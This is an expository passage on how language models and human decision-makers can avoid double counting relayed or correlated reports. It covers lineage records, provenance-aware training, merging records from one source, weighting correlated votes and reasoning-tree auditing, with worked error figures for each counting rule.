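A lineage record, which traces a report to the original observations behind it, avoids double counting because the receiver can count those observations instead of texts. But everyone who passes on a report has to pass on its record too. The record also doesn't show how much error the reports share, so a receiver may discount reports from one source even when they are independent evidence.

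#### Training on lineage

Several experiments found that models recognise a shared source and then fail to use it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tried to close this gap by training two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 4,000 sets of invented reports. Every prompt stated whether a report contained a new observation or relayed an earlier one. The training minimised

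loss = task + 4 × repetition + 2 × update + order

The task term penalises wrong probabilities. The repetition term penalises any change in the model's answer when the added reports only relay old observations or are irrelevant. The update term penalises the model when a new observation moves the log-odds by the wrong amount, regardless of earlier repetition. The order term penalises changes caused by reordering the reports. Schuster and colleagues' training against repetition had no equivalent of the update term.

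Huang and colleagues compared the results with models trained on the task term alone.

| | Qwen3-4B, task only | Qwen3-4B, full training | Phi-4-mini, task only | Phi-4-mini, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in responding to new evidence (log-odds) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Change in belief after eight relays (log-odds) | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |

The correct change after eight relays is zero. A change of 1.01 would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, and a change of 0.09 would raise it to 0.52.

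A model could also avoid drifting by ignoring all new reports. Huang and colleagues checked for this by changing only whether a report was described as a relay or a new observation, keeping its author and content the same. On a scale where 1 is the correct difference in response, Qwen3-4B rose from 0.03 to 0.78 and Phi-4-mini from 0.07 to 0.77. Both models had therefore learned to respond differently to new observations and relays, but the difference was still too small.

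The researchers also simulated a conversation in which people repeated the model's conclusion more often when it sounded more confident. In this setting, the full training reduced drift and errors by 65% to 91%. Part of the advantage may come from having more material, since the full training used 13 versions of each set of reports and the comparison used only seven. The larger limitation is that the prompts always supplied a correct lineage, so the models never had to work it out themselves.

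#### Merging records

A developer can instead stop a source from gaining weight when it appears several times. The simplest approach is to show the receiver only one record per source, but the other records often contain facts that the first left out. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) therefore remove exact copies within each group of records from the same source and merge the remaining passages into a single record (*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*).

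Researchers tested four small models with 160-word excerpts favouring one answer and measured the probability each model gave that answer over a rival. Splitting an excerpt from one document into four records raised this probability by 10 to 33 percentage points, without changing the words. Merging excerpts from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The ranges are nearly identical, so the models seem to have responded more to how the text was divided into records than to whether the sources were separate.

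The content of a record also mattered. A merged record of 160 words raised the probability by 3 to 30 points compared with a record that contained only 40 of those words. A system that keeps only one short record to represent each group would lose this increase.

Someone still has to decide which records belong together. Liu and colleagues point out that the right grouping depends on the claim, because two articles may rely on the same measurement for one claim and on separate measurements for another. They also prove that no program can always recover the correct groups from the text alone, since different arrangements of sources can produce the same text.

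#### Votes and reasoning

When several models answer a question, a program can weight their votes by how often they have been wrong together. Suppose models A and B always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time, while model C errs independently and is right 75% of the time. A majority vote follows A and B, so it is right 70% of the time. Weighting each model by its log-odds of being right doesn't help, because A and B have a combined weight of 1.69 against 1.10 for C. If the program counts A and B as one voter, their combined weight drops to 0.85, so C's answer wins and the group is right 75% of the time.

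Agreement between A and B does not by itself reveal this, so the program again needs questions with known answers.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces majority voting with a comparison of the agents' reasoning. Its system, AgentAuditor, breaks each agent's answer into steps and merges steps with similar meanings to form a tree. Agents that reason alike share a branch, and the tree forks where they disagree. A judge model reads the shared steps before a fork and the next few steps on each side, then chooses the better-supported branch.

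Suppose seven agents read the supplier's loan as due in June and three read it as due in December. The tree forks at the due date, and the judge has to settle only that point. The number of agents that chose June should not matter, because similar steps count as one branch. But the judge sees how many agents support each branch, and language models tend to side with the majority. Yang and colleagues therefore also train the judge on past cases in which the majority was wrong and a minority was right.

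The largest reported gains in accuracy are 5 percentage points over a majority vote and 3 points over an ordinary judge model. If all ten agents misread the due date in the same way, the tree doesn't fork there, so the judge never examines the mistake. Training a judge only on cases where the majority is wrong could also make it side with a minority too often, because it never sees the more common cases in which the majority is right.

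### Choosing between full counting and counting once

Suppose the manager has two informants who each send her three reports about the supplier, as in Shao and colleagues' cases. She can count every report as independent, count only the earliest report from each informant, or count each informant once, using the majority of his three reports. The table gives each rule's average squared error when applied perfectly. The figures for the earliest report differ slightly from those above because they cover all possible cases instead of the sampled ones.

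| Correlation within a source | Count every report | Count the earliest report | Count the majority once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

If the correlation is 0.3, counting every report is better than counting only each informant's earliest one. For example, when all six reports predict bankruptcy and the prior is even, the correct probability is 0.892. Counting every report gives 0.976, which is 8 points too high, and counting only the earliest ones gives 0.775, which is 12 points too low. At a correlation of 0.6, the correct probability falls to 0.829, so the first method is 15 points too high and the second is 5 points too low.

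Counting the majority of an informant's reports is at least as accurate as counting his earliest report at every level of correlation. When his reports split two to one, the earliest may be the one that disagrees with the other two, and the manager would then count him on the wrong side. At a correlation of 0.3, the majority rule already has a smaller error than full counting, so the accuracy lost by counting each informant once depends heavily on which report the manager counts.

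The manager may not know the correlation. Suppose each informant's reports are either fully independent or pure copies, and she must choose a rule before reading them. Counting the earliest report has the lower expected error only if she thinks the chance of copies is above 60%, because 0.0447 × 0.4 about equals 0.0296 × 0.6. For the majority rule, the threshold is 39%. She may be able to do better after reading the reports, because if either informant's reports contradict each other, they can't be copies, and she should count all six.
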